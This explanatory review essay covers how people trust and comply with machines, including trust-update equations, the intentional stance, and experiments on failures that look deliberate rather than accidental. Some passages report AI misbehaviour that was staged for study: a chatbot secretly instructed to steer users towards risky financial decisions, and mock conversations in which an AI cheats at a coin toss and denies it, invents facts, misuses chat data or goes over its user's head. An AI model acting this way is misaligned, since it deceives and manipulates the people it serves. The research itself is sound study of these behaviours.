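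The same experiment helps explain people's starting values. When someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational, but some of it seems reasonable when the same AI does both tasks. People who were generally more inclined to trust automation also started higher, by about 8 points out of 100 for each point on a five-point scale of that inclination.

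### From trust to compliance

If a wrong choice is equally bad whether it was the machine's idea or the person's own, the person does best by complying whenever the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Suppose the trust ratings are the machine's chance of being right. After the failure that lowered trust from 0.80 to 0.57, someone whose own chance is 0.4 should keep complying, but someone whose own chance is 0.7 should switch to refusing. A loss of trust changes the best choice only if it takes the machine's chance of being right below the person's own, which is one reason why trust ratings can fall a long way while compliance hardly changes.

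There is evidence that people weigh the two chances against each other. Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis on the pasteurisation plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, used a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's individual bias, to account for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. Those biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation, so part of the fit comes from those attitudes rather than from the rule.

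Biswas and colleagues found that people handed over more often when they thought the AI more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves. Belief in the AI had a stronger effect than self-confidence, although the rule gives them equal weight. People also switched gradually, whereas the rule implies a sudden switch when one overtakes the other. They estimate that raising someone's belief in the AI by 40 points would increase a 40 percent probability of handing over to 59 percent.

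When the stakes are unequal, the probabilities alone do not settle the matter. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, put the possible loss at the centre of their account. They define trust as a belief that the other party will act to reduce one's risk, in a situation where one has put one's outcomes at risk. On this view, a situation calls for trust only if it meets four conditions:

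- If the person trusts, the outcome depends on what the other party does.
- If the person does not trust, it does not.
- Trusting and being well served is better than not trusting, which is better than trusting and being let down.
- The person thinks it likely enough that the other party will serve them well.

The risk of trusting is the loss from being let down multiplied by the probability of being let down. The person trusts if they will tolerate this risk in that situation. If following a guide robot is worth 10 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the risk of following is 0.20 × 10 = 2 before the failure, when trust is 0.80, and 0.43 × 10 = 4.3 after it, when trust is 0.57. If waiting for help is worth 6, someone who wants the best average result should tolerate a risk of up to 10 − 6 = 4, and so should follow the robot before the failure but wait after it. A more cautious person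 would have a lower limit.

Wagner and colleagues tested the conditions by giving 128 people short stories about investments, navigation and hiring. People agreed 93 percent of the time that the stories meeting the conditions involved trust, but only 66 percent of the time that the other stories did not, so people sometimes see trust in situations that don't meet the definition.

### Adding intent

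None of these equations includes what the person thinks the machine is trying to do. An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose a machine is either well-meaning and right 90 percent of the time, or ill-meaning and right 10 percent of the time. Someone who is 95 percent sure that it means well should expect its next instruction to be right with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

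Then an instruction fails. A well-meaning instructor would fail 10 percent of the time and an ill-meaning one 90 percent, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this one means well is now:

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.68

The chance that the next instruction is right falls to 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.1, or 0.64. For someone who began 99.9 percent sure of the instructor's good intent, the same failure lowers that chance only from 0.899 to 0.893. A person whose own chance of being right is 0.7 should stop complying in the first case and keep complying in the second.

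Further failures in a row have the following effect:

| Failures in a row | Chance next instruction is right, if 95% sure at first | If 99.9% sure at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

When someone firmly believes that the machine has good intent, the first failures barely reduce their trust, but further failures reduce it quickly. Recovery also differs from the Beta model. Here, one success after one failure restores trust completely, because the two outcomes are equally strong evidence about intent, in opposite directions.

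These results depend heavily on the assumption that ill-meaning instructors are nearly always wrong. If one were right 80 percent of the time, perhaps to keep people following until an instruction that mattered, a failure would be weak evidence of bad intent. Trust would fall only from 0.895 to 0.890 for the person who began 95 percent sure that the instructor meant well. The calculation also fixes the well-meaning instructor's ability at 90 percent, although a real person would wonder after three failures whether the instructor was incompetent. Experiments that present the same failure as either a choice or an inability can test whether people distinguish bad intent from incompetence.

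### What the equations leave out

Guo and Yang's model counts every outcome as either a success or a failure, so a missed threat lowers trust as much as a needless warning, and a dangerous error as much as a trivial one. Lee and Moray's equation includes the size of a fault, but not the danger the operator is in. Raeth and Reising added danger in their version for pilots, in which trust recovers less fully when the danger is greater. They ran it on scripted combat missions without pilots, so its results were untested predictions.

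Guo and Yang also assume that the machine's ability never changes and that people learn the result of each task at once. Outside the laboratory, people often learn whether an instruction was right only by following it. A driver who ignores a detour may never find out whether it was faster. The person in the example whose own chance is 0.7 should stop complying after one failure, and may then never see the 16 successes that would restore their trust. An equation fitted to experiments in which everyone sees every result will therefore overestimate how easily trust recovers outside the laboratory.

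The choice rule and Wagner and colleagues' framework both assume people compare their options, which they may not do in an emergency. The framework predicted that people would refuse to follow a robot after it had made mistakes, but in the group's staged fire most people still followed it. Many had not noticed the exit sign that pointed another way, so they may not have realised they had a choice.

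People's own decisions can also affect how they see the machine. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which a simulated robot advised people whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The robot's advice followed a fixed script, so people who worked with the same version got different results only because they made different choices about when to follow it. People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after Gurney and colleagues controlled for how often they had complied. In the experiment with 45 buildings, ten more correct choices were associated with a rating about one point higher on a seven-point scale. The result is a correlation, and it may not hold for other tasks. But an equation that uses only the machine's record would predict the same trust for everyone who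 worked with the same version, even though they differed on whether the robot cared about them.

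## How do people come to see intentions behind a machine's instructions?

Some people in Gurney and colleagues' experiments must have thought of the robot as something that could care about them, or at least answered as though it could. People can do this without believing the machine has a mind. A driver who says her navigation app "wants" her to leave the motorway may mean only that it will keep repeating the instruction.

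### Predicting a machine by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) explain them with everyday examples. A chemist who uses the laws of physics to predict how molecules will behave takes the physical stance. A driver who presses the brake takes the design stance. She expects the car to slow down because its makers designed it to, and she doesn't need to know anything about the brake's atoms. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

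A driver might reason that her navigation app wants to get her home quickly and believes the motorway is jammed, so it will send her off at the next exit. This is far easier than tracing what the software does, and it usually gives the right answer. If the detour ends on a dirt track, she has to revise her explanation. She can decide that the app mistook the track for a road, or that it had a different goal, such as keeping cars off the motorway. Or she can return to the design stance and call the detour a fault. A false belief or a fault counts against the app's ability, while a different goal counts against its benevolence.

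*Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) points out that taking the intentional stance toward a machine means attributing to it the mental states it would be rational for it to have. A faulty machine does not behave rationally, so someone who maintains this stance may explain a bug as intentional. Errors may even prompt people to adopt the stance. Marchesi and colleagues give the example of a phone owner who treats the phone as a device when it beeps for a text message, but asks it "why are you so stupid?" when its voice assistant gets an answer wrong.

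### What the InStance questionnaire measures

Marchesi and colleagues created the InStance questionnaire to find out whether people take the intentional stance towards a humanoid robot, iCub. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of the robot doing something and two sentences explaining why. One explanation is mechanical, such as calibration, and the other is mental, such as curiosity. People move a slider towards the explanation they find more plausible, on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

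The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 41. Of the 89 who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 (70 percent) averaged below 50 and the other 27 averaged above it. Their individual answers clustered towards the ends of the slider, so they tended to choose one kind of explanation for each scene rather than mix the two.

Marchesi and colleagues tested whether the average differed from 0, and it did. But an average of 0 would have required everybody to choose the completely mechanical answer every time, and someone who moved the slider at random would score about 50. The differences between scenarios are better evidence, because average scores ranged from 10 to 78. Nine scenarios scored above 50, and eight of those nine showed the robot with one person. The published scores average 54 for the 11 scenes with one person and 35 for the 21 scenes with none. (The two scenes with two people scored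 only 33 and 24.)

Marchesi and colleagues nevertheless report no difference between social and solitary scenes. They analyzed which scenarios people answered alike, not how high the scenarios scored. The scenes also differed in what the robot did and how the sentences described it, so the presence of a person may not explain differences in scores. If it does, people should take the intentional stance toward machines that give instructions more than toward most machines, since these always have a person to instruct.

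The questionnaire has other limits. Someone who thinks the robot looked at a ball both out of curiosity and because its software tracks round objects has to leave the slider near the middle, as does someone with no idea. A high score does not show that a person thinks the robot means well, because kind and hostile motives both count as mental. There is also no human score for comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human actor, but participants found it very strange. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) later validated a revised version in two studies, but that version still asks people to weigh a mechanical description against a mental one.

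Studies using other methods have produced different results. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes surveys in which people rated a robot's behaviour as about as intentional as the same behaviour by a human. It also notes that people who read a scenario or look at a picture are considering the behaviour in the abstract rather than reacting to it. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which areas involved in thinking about other minds became active when people dealt with a human partner, but not when they dealt with a robot or a computer program.

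### Social habits and perceived minds

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people automatically respond to computers socially, whatever they believe about them. In their view, human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so praise from a computer sets off the same reaction as praise from a person. In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught people some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. People who rated the computer on that same machine gave it an average score of 5.6, while people who rated it on an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were being polite to it.

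That comparison had only ten people in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. The new sample was large enough to rule out a difference close to the original one. Heyselaar suggests that people respond this way only while a technology is new. The participants may instead have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite to both. In either case, politeness is weak evidence that people see intentions in a machine, because Nass and Reeves's theory does not require them to.

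Research on mind perception examines what kind of mind people think something has. *The impact of intelligent robot service failures on customer responses* credits mind perception theory to the psychologist Kurt Gray and describes two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to plan, judge and act, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and joy. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports ratings of many real AI systems on both. People rated Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, highest for agency, about level with a chicken. They rated Jennie, a robot dog, highest for experience, but far below an ant.

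If people see machines this way, they should find it easier to believe that an app is trying to do something than that it cares about them. But intentions do not clearly belong to agency. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim et al., 2025) asked 470 US adults how far large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have each of 40 mental capacities. On a seven-point scale, the average was 4.60 for a group of capacities that included reasoning and remembering, and 1.75 for a group that included having intentions, free will and self-awareness. So most of these people thought that a chatbot could reason, but probably few thought that it could intend anything.

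A short message can slightly change people's beliefs about a machine's intentions. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants first watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as companions with intentions of their own. They then rated the models an average of 2.15 on the group of capacities that includes intentions, compared with 1.62 among all other participants. Chen and colleagues replicated the videos' effect on beliefs with 604 people nine months later. In the first experiment, however, people who saw the companion video trusted the models' output less than people who saw a video presenting the models as tools (4.31 against 4.77).

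### The people behind the machine

People may also see in a machine the intentions of those who made it or decided to use it. Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, and *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) extends this point to employers who adopt automation. If two warehouses run identical software, a packer whose employer has treated her fairly may take an instruction to skip a scan as help, while a packer in the other warehouse may take it as a way to make her pack more parcels.

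Lucas and colleagues also argue that people start out assuming machines are benevolent. A worker beside a new robot, for example, assumes that somebody designed it not to hurt her. People make this assumption even when the developers had selfish or malicious aims. Trust between people usually develops in the opposite order, beginning with watching what a stranger does and ending with faith in the stranger's motives.

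The article is a review with no new data on this point. It begins by noting that the first workplace automation was a flour mill built in 1785, and that workers of that period were already suspicious of such devices because they feared for their jobs. This seems to contradict the assumption, but both claims can be true if they concern different intentions. A worker can trust a robot not to crush her hand and still think her employer bought it to replace her.

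It is also unclear how firmly people assume good intent. In the previous section's example, a person who was 99.9 percent sure of an instructor's good intent lost almost no trust after one failure. Lucas and colleagues instead expect blind faith in a machine to disappear once it makes an error. People may assume good intent simply because they have never questioned it, in which case one bad instruction could be enough to make them do so.

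### Explaining a failure

According to attribution theory, when an instruction fails, people ask whether the agent or the circumstances caused the failure, whether anyone could have controlled the cause, and whether it is likely to recur. People make similar judgments about even very simple things. Gurney and colleagues describe a 1944 experiment in which people watched an animation of moving shapes and spontaneously described one as a bully, attributing its behavior to a trait, and another as afraid of a particular event, attributing its behavior to the situation.

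For a driver whose detour ended on a dirt track, the answers might look like this:

| Explanation | Did the cause lie in the app? | Could anyone have controlled it? | Will it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flash flood had just washed the road away | No | No | Unlikely |
| The map showed a farm track as a road | Yes | The company could have checked | Yes, until someone corrects the map |
| The company diverts some drivers to relieve the motorway | Yes | The company chose it | Yes, whenever traffic is heavy |

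A wrong map and a company's deliberate diversion both give a driver good reason to doubt the next detour, but only the diversion shows that the company was willing to make her journey worse. She can therefore decide whether to comply next time mainly by considering whether the cause will recur, but to judge intent she needs to know who had control over the cause.

*The impact of intelligent robot service failures on customer responses* notes that people see a failure as controllable if it comes from a lack of effort rather than a lack of capacity. This distinction is hard to apply to a machine. A waiter can be lazy, but it is hard to say what a lack of effort by a navigation app would be. People then ask whether the company could have prevented the failure, and their answer can change even if the app does not. If drivers have complained for a year about being sent down a farm track, the company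 begins to look as if it has chosen to leave the track on the map.

People seem readier to explain odd behaviour as a mistake when they think it comes from a machine. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, had 59 Mandarin speakers read short exchanges. In one, someone says they ate fried chicken all day and gets the reply "You eat so healthily!" About half the participants believed the replies came from a person and half that they came from an AI companion, though the replies were identical. Participants put 455 of the AI's contradictory replies down to misunderstanding, compared with 177 of the human's, and called 634 of the AI's replies ironic, compared with 842 of the human's.

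So irony was the most common explanation even for the AI, which is why Rao and colleagues call the stance partial. The participants were reading other people's conversations and had nothing to lose, whereas a person who has just followed a bad instruction has more reason to look for someone to blame.

### When a person's own results affect the judgement

People can also wrongly attribute the effects of their own decisions to something about the machine. Gurney and colleagues connect their results with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain events by someone's character when the situation mattered more. In their experiments, anyone who entered a dangerous building without protective gear "died", so a participant could "die" by ignoring a robot's correct warning.

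The first experiment had 24 buildings, and the analysis covers 199 people. Some had a robot that was always right, while others had one that was right 80 percent of the time. The robots also differed in how they explained their advice. Each additional correct choice a person made was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher, a slightly larger difference than in the second experiment, which had 159 people. People who made more correct choices also rated the robot's integrity higher in the first experiment, but not in the second. The integrity scale had only three items, so it is less reliable.

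The effect on ratings of the robot's benevolence is fairly small compared with how much those ratings varied overall. Adding people's compliance and correct choices to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from 5 to 10 percent in the first experiment and from about 3 to 11 percent in the second. Gurney and colleagues could not tell what caused the effect. People who did badly may have been in a worse mood, or may have preferred to blame the robot rather than themselves. More careful people may also have both chosen better and given kinder ratings.

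Ratings of benevolence are ambiguous here too. Someone who thinks a robot knows nothing should agree that it "would not knowingly do anything to hurt me", and that answer would count as a belief in its goodwill. Gurney and colleagues add that just asking whether a machine was benevolent may prompt people to think of it as human.

### People who see no betrayal

People often leave out a machine's motives when they describe its behaviour in their own words. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025), 28 people who were not AI experts looked at seven mock conversations with ChatGPT, each written to show a different moral violation. In the betrayal scenario, the AI reveals after many years that it has been using the person's chat history to improve its own performance and profitability. Fifteen people had mixed feelings about this, six thought it was good, and six thought it was bad.

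They talked about consent and privacy, and some said the user should have known, but none of them described it as disloyal. One said, "I think the AI is being AI." Similarly, when the AI invented absurd facts about Hawaii for someone planning a holiday, Banks counted 19 mentions of unintentional falsehood and 7 of deception.

But the same people did see trickery in another conversation. The AI proposed a coin toss in which the user had to donate to an AI welfare charity if they lost. It then won three times in a row and denied cheating. Twenty of the 28 people called this bad, and they often spoke of manipulation, scamming or cheating. People used the most language about intentions in a military scenario where the AI bypassed its user and went to senior officers. One said that "he was trying to do that for the safety of the team members."

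This pattern fits the ratings of agency and experience. People described the AI as trying to do things and as tricking someone, both of which take planning. They did not describe it as disloyal, and disloyalty seems to require some attachment to the person. The betrayal scenario may also have tested loyalty poorly, because many people already expect technology companies to use their data. Banks interviewed a small group with few conservatives, was the only person to analyse the interviews, and showed people invented conversations involving somebody else. The results show that people can discuss a machine's bad behaviour without mentioning malice, but not how common that is.

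Many interviewees blamed people instead. In every scenario, some faulted the user, the programmers or both. One said that the AI was "looking out for its best interests" and added that this would come from whoever had programmed it. This interviewee attributed an interest to the machine and then traced it to a person. A questionnaire that asked only about the machine would have missed the link to the person.

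### Talking as if, and believing

Such remarks are easy to overinterpret. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the intentional stance is a practical strategy, which people can use without assuming anything about what the machine is really like. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, makes the same point about robots and notes that few experiments have aimed to study whether people believe that a robot's mind exists. Two drivers who say that an app wants them to turn left will predict the same next instruction even if only one of them believes it literally, so their predictions cannot show which one does.

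People who attribute intentions to a machine do not always believe it has them. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of earlier studies, which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge have none. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* accepts that some users do this for fun or as role play, but argues that a significant number may mean it, and points to people who took extreme actions after becoming attached to a chatbot. The low ratings in Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that literal belief in a language model's intentions is uncommon among US adults, at least when researchers ask about it directly.

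The difference between talking as if an app has wishes and believing that it does should matter most after a failure. A person who was only talking that way can drop the idea and look for a fault in the map, but a person who believed it must explain the app's motive. Someone who is certain the app has no mind can still suspect the intentions of the company that runs it, and may be right. Experiments on whether suspected intent changes compliance therefore need to ask people whose intent they suspect.

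## Does a failure cost more when it looks intended?

People think worse of a machine's goodwill when its failure looks deliberate than when it looks accidental. There is much less evidence that they also become less likely to follow its instructions. Most experiments on the question collected ratings. The one that compared clumsy with selfish failures while people had real money at stake found no difference in what they did, but it was too small to rule one out.

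People who suspect that a machine misled them on purpose may comply less because they expect it will probably do so again. The same loss may also feel worse when it seems intended. Behavioural economists call this second effect betrayal aversion, and they measure it by asking people how high the chance of a good result must be before they would take a risk. People averse to betrayal want better odds when the result depends on another person's choice than when it depends on a lottery, even if the money is the same.

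In the earlier guide-robot example, following the robot is worth 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and waiting for help is worth 6, so a person should follow only if the robot's chance of being right is at least 60 percent. Suppose the person finds being misled on purpose 2 points worse than being misled by accident, so that a deliberately wrong route is worth −2. They should then follow only if 10p − 2(1 − p) is at least 6, where p is the robot's chance of being right, which requires p to be at least 67 percent. If the robot is right 64 percent of the time, they should follow it if they think its failures are accidental, but not if they think its failures are deliberate.

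These numbers are invented, and people may not feel this aversion towards a machine. That depends on whether they see it as more like a person or a lottery.

### A weak sensor or a calculated risk

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of an error with a deliberate choice. In the study, 44 students, nearly all Dutch, played scouts on two simulated military missions. A partner that could detect explosives led the way and gave three spoken instructions on each mission. The partner was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled the robot, while students with the human partner met the person who played the soldier.

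Shortly after the first instruction, the students learned that they had avoided an explosive. Shortly after the second, one went off a few metres ahead of them without hurting them. The partner then explained what had happened. On one mission, it said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time, although this put the student in danger. Each student heard both explanations, and Kox and colleagues varied the order.

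The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points in each mission. The averages below combine ratings of the human and robot partners.

| Rating and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
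| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered the students' ratings of their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, and ability fell about twice as far as the other two. The ability rating partly recovered whichever explanation the students heard. Benevolence and integrity recovered almost fully when they heard that the sensor was at fault, but when they heard that the partner had chosen the risk, integrity hardly moved and benevolence fell again. The two partners ended up 1.1 points apart on benevolence, although both had led the students into the same explosion.

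The partner that chose the faster route gained nothing by it. The students had been ordered to search the area as thoroughly and as quickly as possible, so they might have been expected to share the partner's priority. Kox and colleagues chose this case because they think a robot that puts a group's goal ahead of one person's safety is more realistic than a greedy or malicious one. They add that trained soldiers might have been more understanding than students.

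Some of the recovery may have had nothing to do with the explanations. Every mission included one, and by the last rating the students had also walked on for a while without another explosion. That alone could have raised the ratings, but it cannot explain why benevolence fell further after the choice. The wording is a bigger problem, because only the error message included an admission, "I failed to advise you correctly", which Kox and colleagues think may have worked as an apology. Part of the gap in benevolence may therefore come from the lack of an apology in the choice message.

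Kox and colleagues had expected the choice to restore more belief in the partner's ability than the error, since a choice does not suggest a lack of competence, but it did no better. One reason may be that some students saw the partner as separate from its sensor and so did not blame it for the sensor's faults. One wrote about the robot, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." This distinction is not much use to anyone deciding whether to follow the next instruction, because the sensor was as weak as before and the partner would go on relying on it.

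The pattern was the same for the human and the robot. This was surprising because earlier work by Hidalgo and colleagues had concluded that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their results. But the study was a weak test of whether people judge the two differently. Both partners were characters on a screen who talked over a headset and could not hear a reply, and students rated the soldier only 2.7 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot.

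The students were told to stay as close to the partner as possible and had no way to disobey, so these results do not show what they would have done if they had been free to choose. The closest measure of compliance was how strongly they agreed that they would take the partner on another mission. Agreement averaged about 3.0 after the error and 2.5 after the choice, and the difference was not significant. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference would have had to be about 0.6 points to reach significance, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

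### Robots that state a purpose

The students learned only after the explosion that speed took priority over their safety, and Kox and colleagues think they might have reacted less negatively if they had known from the start. Two experiments on security robots tested whether stating a purpose affects trust, but neither involved a failure that looked deliberate.

In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 people watched a video of a robot that checked three visitors' credentials and used a non-lethal weapon on one of them. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and its stated social intent. Both affected how trustworthy people thought the robot was, and reliability also affected how much they trusted it.

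Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, asked 340 people online about a similar robot. People trusted the robot more when its described intent was benevolent than when it was self-protective. The researchers also varied how much authority the robot had to make its own decisions, and concluded that intent may matter most when the robot can choose how to act on it.

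That conclusion makes sense. A smoke alarm sounds at a set level of smoke, so calling it caring doesn't make anyone more or less safe. But a guide robot that chooses between a short route and a safe one can put something else ahead of the person following it. If so, perceived intent should matter more as machines make more of their own decisions. However, people in these experiments only gave their opinions of the robot. They didn't have to obey it, which makes it easier to approve of a robot that sounds kind.

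### Judging aims separately from skill

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people played an online game with a drone that searched for targets in different kinds of weather. They could let the drone choose where to search, or give up three points to choose for themselves. Half thought the drone was a robot and half thought another player was steering it, but software made the decisions in both cases. The drones varied in capability, and some chose areas with many targets but a low chance of success, while others chose safer areas.

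After five searches, people made the same kind of decision about mapping land and fighting fires, this time without seeing the results. The main analysis covers the 200 who thought they were working with a robot.

Participants could tell skill from aims fairly well. On average, they rated the more capable drones 52 out of 100 for capability and the less capable ones 29. They rated the risk-taking drones 66 for taking risks and the cautious ones 42. They also carried the two judgements over to new tasks separately. Fighting fires involved the same kind of risk as searching but a different skill. Participants' ratings of the drone's willingness to take risks changed less for firefighting than for mapping, and their ratings of its capability changed more.

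People's judgements of the drone's capability and intention both helped to predict whether they left it in control, but the effect of intention depended on whether they preferred the safer or the riskier option. According to the published model, when people who preferred the safer option rated the drone's intention to take risks 25 points higher, the odds that they left it in control fell by about 36 percent. Among people who preferred the riskier option, the same difference raised the odds by about 73 percent. When people rated the drone 25 points more capable, the odds were about 26 percent higher in both groups. Removing intention from the model worsened its fit to the decisions more than removing capability did.

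This is good evidence that people respond to what they think a machine is trying to achieve as well as to how good they think it is. It is weaker evidence about blame, because "intention" here meant willingness to take risks, and a drone that took a chance on bad weather did not intend to harm anybody. The most similar case is the partner that chose the faster route, and this result suggests that a student in a greater hurry might have forgiven that partner. Stated trust again differed from behaviour. People who thought another player was steering the drone reported more trust in it than people who thought a robot was, but they were not significantly more willing to leave it in control.

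### The same loss for different reasons

To find out whether ill will costs more than incompetence, an experiment has to keep the loss the same and vary only the reason for it. Alarcon and colleagues did this in the game in which people lent real money to a human or robot runner. The runner collected boxes in a maze over five rounds, and how many it collected determined how much it earned. In the third and fourth rounds it let the lender down in one of three ways:

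- It ran badly, bumping into buildings and searching places with no boxes.
- It ran well but returned less money than it had promised.
- It mostly collected red boxes, which paid the runner and nobody else.

The lender got the same amount back in each case. If people punish selfishness more than clumsiness, they should have lent less to the runner that went for the red boxes. Loans fell as the game went on, but the reason for the loss had no detectable effect on their size.

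Their ratings suggest that the reasons did not come across as intended. Clumsiness lowered ratings of the runner's ability more than selfishness or dishonesty did, but all three lowered ratings of benevolence about equally. People may have taken any poor return as a sign that the runner did not care about them, or they may have disliked the runner and marked it down on everything. Alarcon and colleagues also point out that a robot keeping money may have confused people, since it has no use for any.

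After the losses, people lent more to the robot than to the human, although both had cost them the same. Alarcon and colleagues suggest, from a related pattern in the ratings of integrity, that people may not have thought a robot capable of betraying them. If betrayal aversion explained the larger loans, the robot's advantage should have been greatest when the runner was selfish or broke a promise, and small or absent when it merely ran badly. The experiment showed no sign of this. A simpler possible explanation is that the robot sat on a desk near the lender, moving and talking, while the human runner was out of sight in another room.

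The study had 44 participants, only about seven for each combination of runner and reason, and Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered. It could have detected only very large differences between the reasons. It is therefore poor evidence that intent has no effect on behaviour, but it is the only one of these experiments that tested the question properly. Kox and colleagues cite a later experiment by Alarcon's group in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of benevolence or integrity.

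### When a hidden aim comes to light

Participants in an experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, October 2026) had access to much stronger evidence of bad intent. The researchers asked 488 US adults to get advice from a chatbot on a subject such as managing money. They had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful aim, such as high-risk financial decisions, and to keep that aim secret.

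For 250 people the conversation looked like any other. The other 238 saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, warning them that it could be manipulative. From then on, a label marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and people could open an explanation of the tactic and of the hidden incentive behind it. The labels were based on the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so they did not depend on software guessing its motives. (Smith and colleagues had tried such software, and it hardly ever agreed with human judges beyond chance.)

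People who saw the labels agreed less that the chatbot had good intentions. Their average rating was 3.51, against 5.02 for those who did not see them, a large difference of 0.84 standard deviations. They also rated the chatbot as less ethical (by 0.85 standard deviations), less reliable (0.78) and, to a smaller extent, less capable (0.52). People therefore mostly separated the chatbot's abilities from its intentions. Nothing in the labels suggested that it was incompetent, so people may have rated its capability lower because they disliked it.

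The labels had a smaller effect on what people said they would do than on what they thought of the chatbot's motives. Their intention to act on at least some of the advice differed by 0.52 standard deviations. To measure how far the chatbot changed people's opinions, Smith and colleagues also asked them to rate how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot tried to raise that rating. The rating rose by 15.3 points on average without the labels and by 3.3 points with them.

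A change of opinion is closer to compliance than a trust rating is, because it shows how much the advice influenced someone, but it is still not the same as moving one's savings. It is also unclear how much the labels protected people by making them suspicious of the chatbot's motives. The labels highlighted phrases and explained how they might be influencing the reader, which would help someone see that an argument was weak even if they thought the chatbot meant well. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed to show some people labels that marked the same bad arguments as honest mistakes.

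People's replies suggest that they paid more attention to the chatbot's arguments than to its motives. Smith and colleagues sorted 1,927 messages from the group with labels. People disputed the substance of what the chatbot wrote in 28 percent of the messages, challenged its motives in fewer than 5 percent, and went along with it despite the warnings in about 40 percent. People who went along more often also moved further towards the chatbot's aim (r = 0.28), but those who challenged its motives more often did not reliably move less. These are only correlations, and people who were already sceptical may have argued more.

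At the end of the study, the researchers told everybody about the hidden aim. People who had seen the labels still rated the advice lower than the others did, so learning about the motive afterwards did not have the same effect as seeing it at the time. Those who had seen the labels also lost more of their belief that AI assistants in general act in their users' interests. None of the equations discussed earlier would predict this wider loss, because each describes a person's experience with one machine. If suspicion spreads in this way, one company's manipulative chatbot could make people less willing to follow advice from another company's honest one.

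### Errors by a robot with good manners

People can take a machine's failure personally without being told that the machine had a motive. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026) tested whether a lifelike manner makes this more likely.

According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, and spoke the same words while keeping still with the others. Each man chatted with the robot and then did two tasks. In the first, he chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different one. In the second, he ranked five paintings and could change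 his ranking after hearing the robot's criticism. The researchers counted how often he changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

The first two interactions went smoothly. In the third, the robot interrupted, wandered off the subject and gave illogical reasons for its suggestions. Trust fell sharply, and the robot's influence over the men's decisions fell by more than half.

Accounts of the study differ on whether the expressive robot lost more trust. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and more dramatically, while Drexel University's article describes a sharp fall for both versions. The safest account to rely on is the summary by four of the researchers, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). It reports that errors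 reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, but that the robot's manner changed how people's brains handled the errors.

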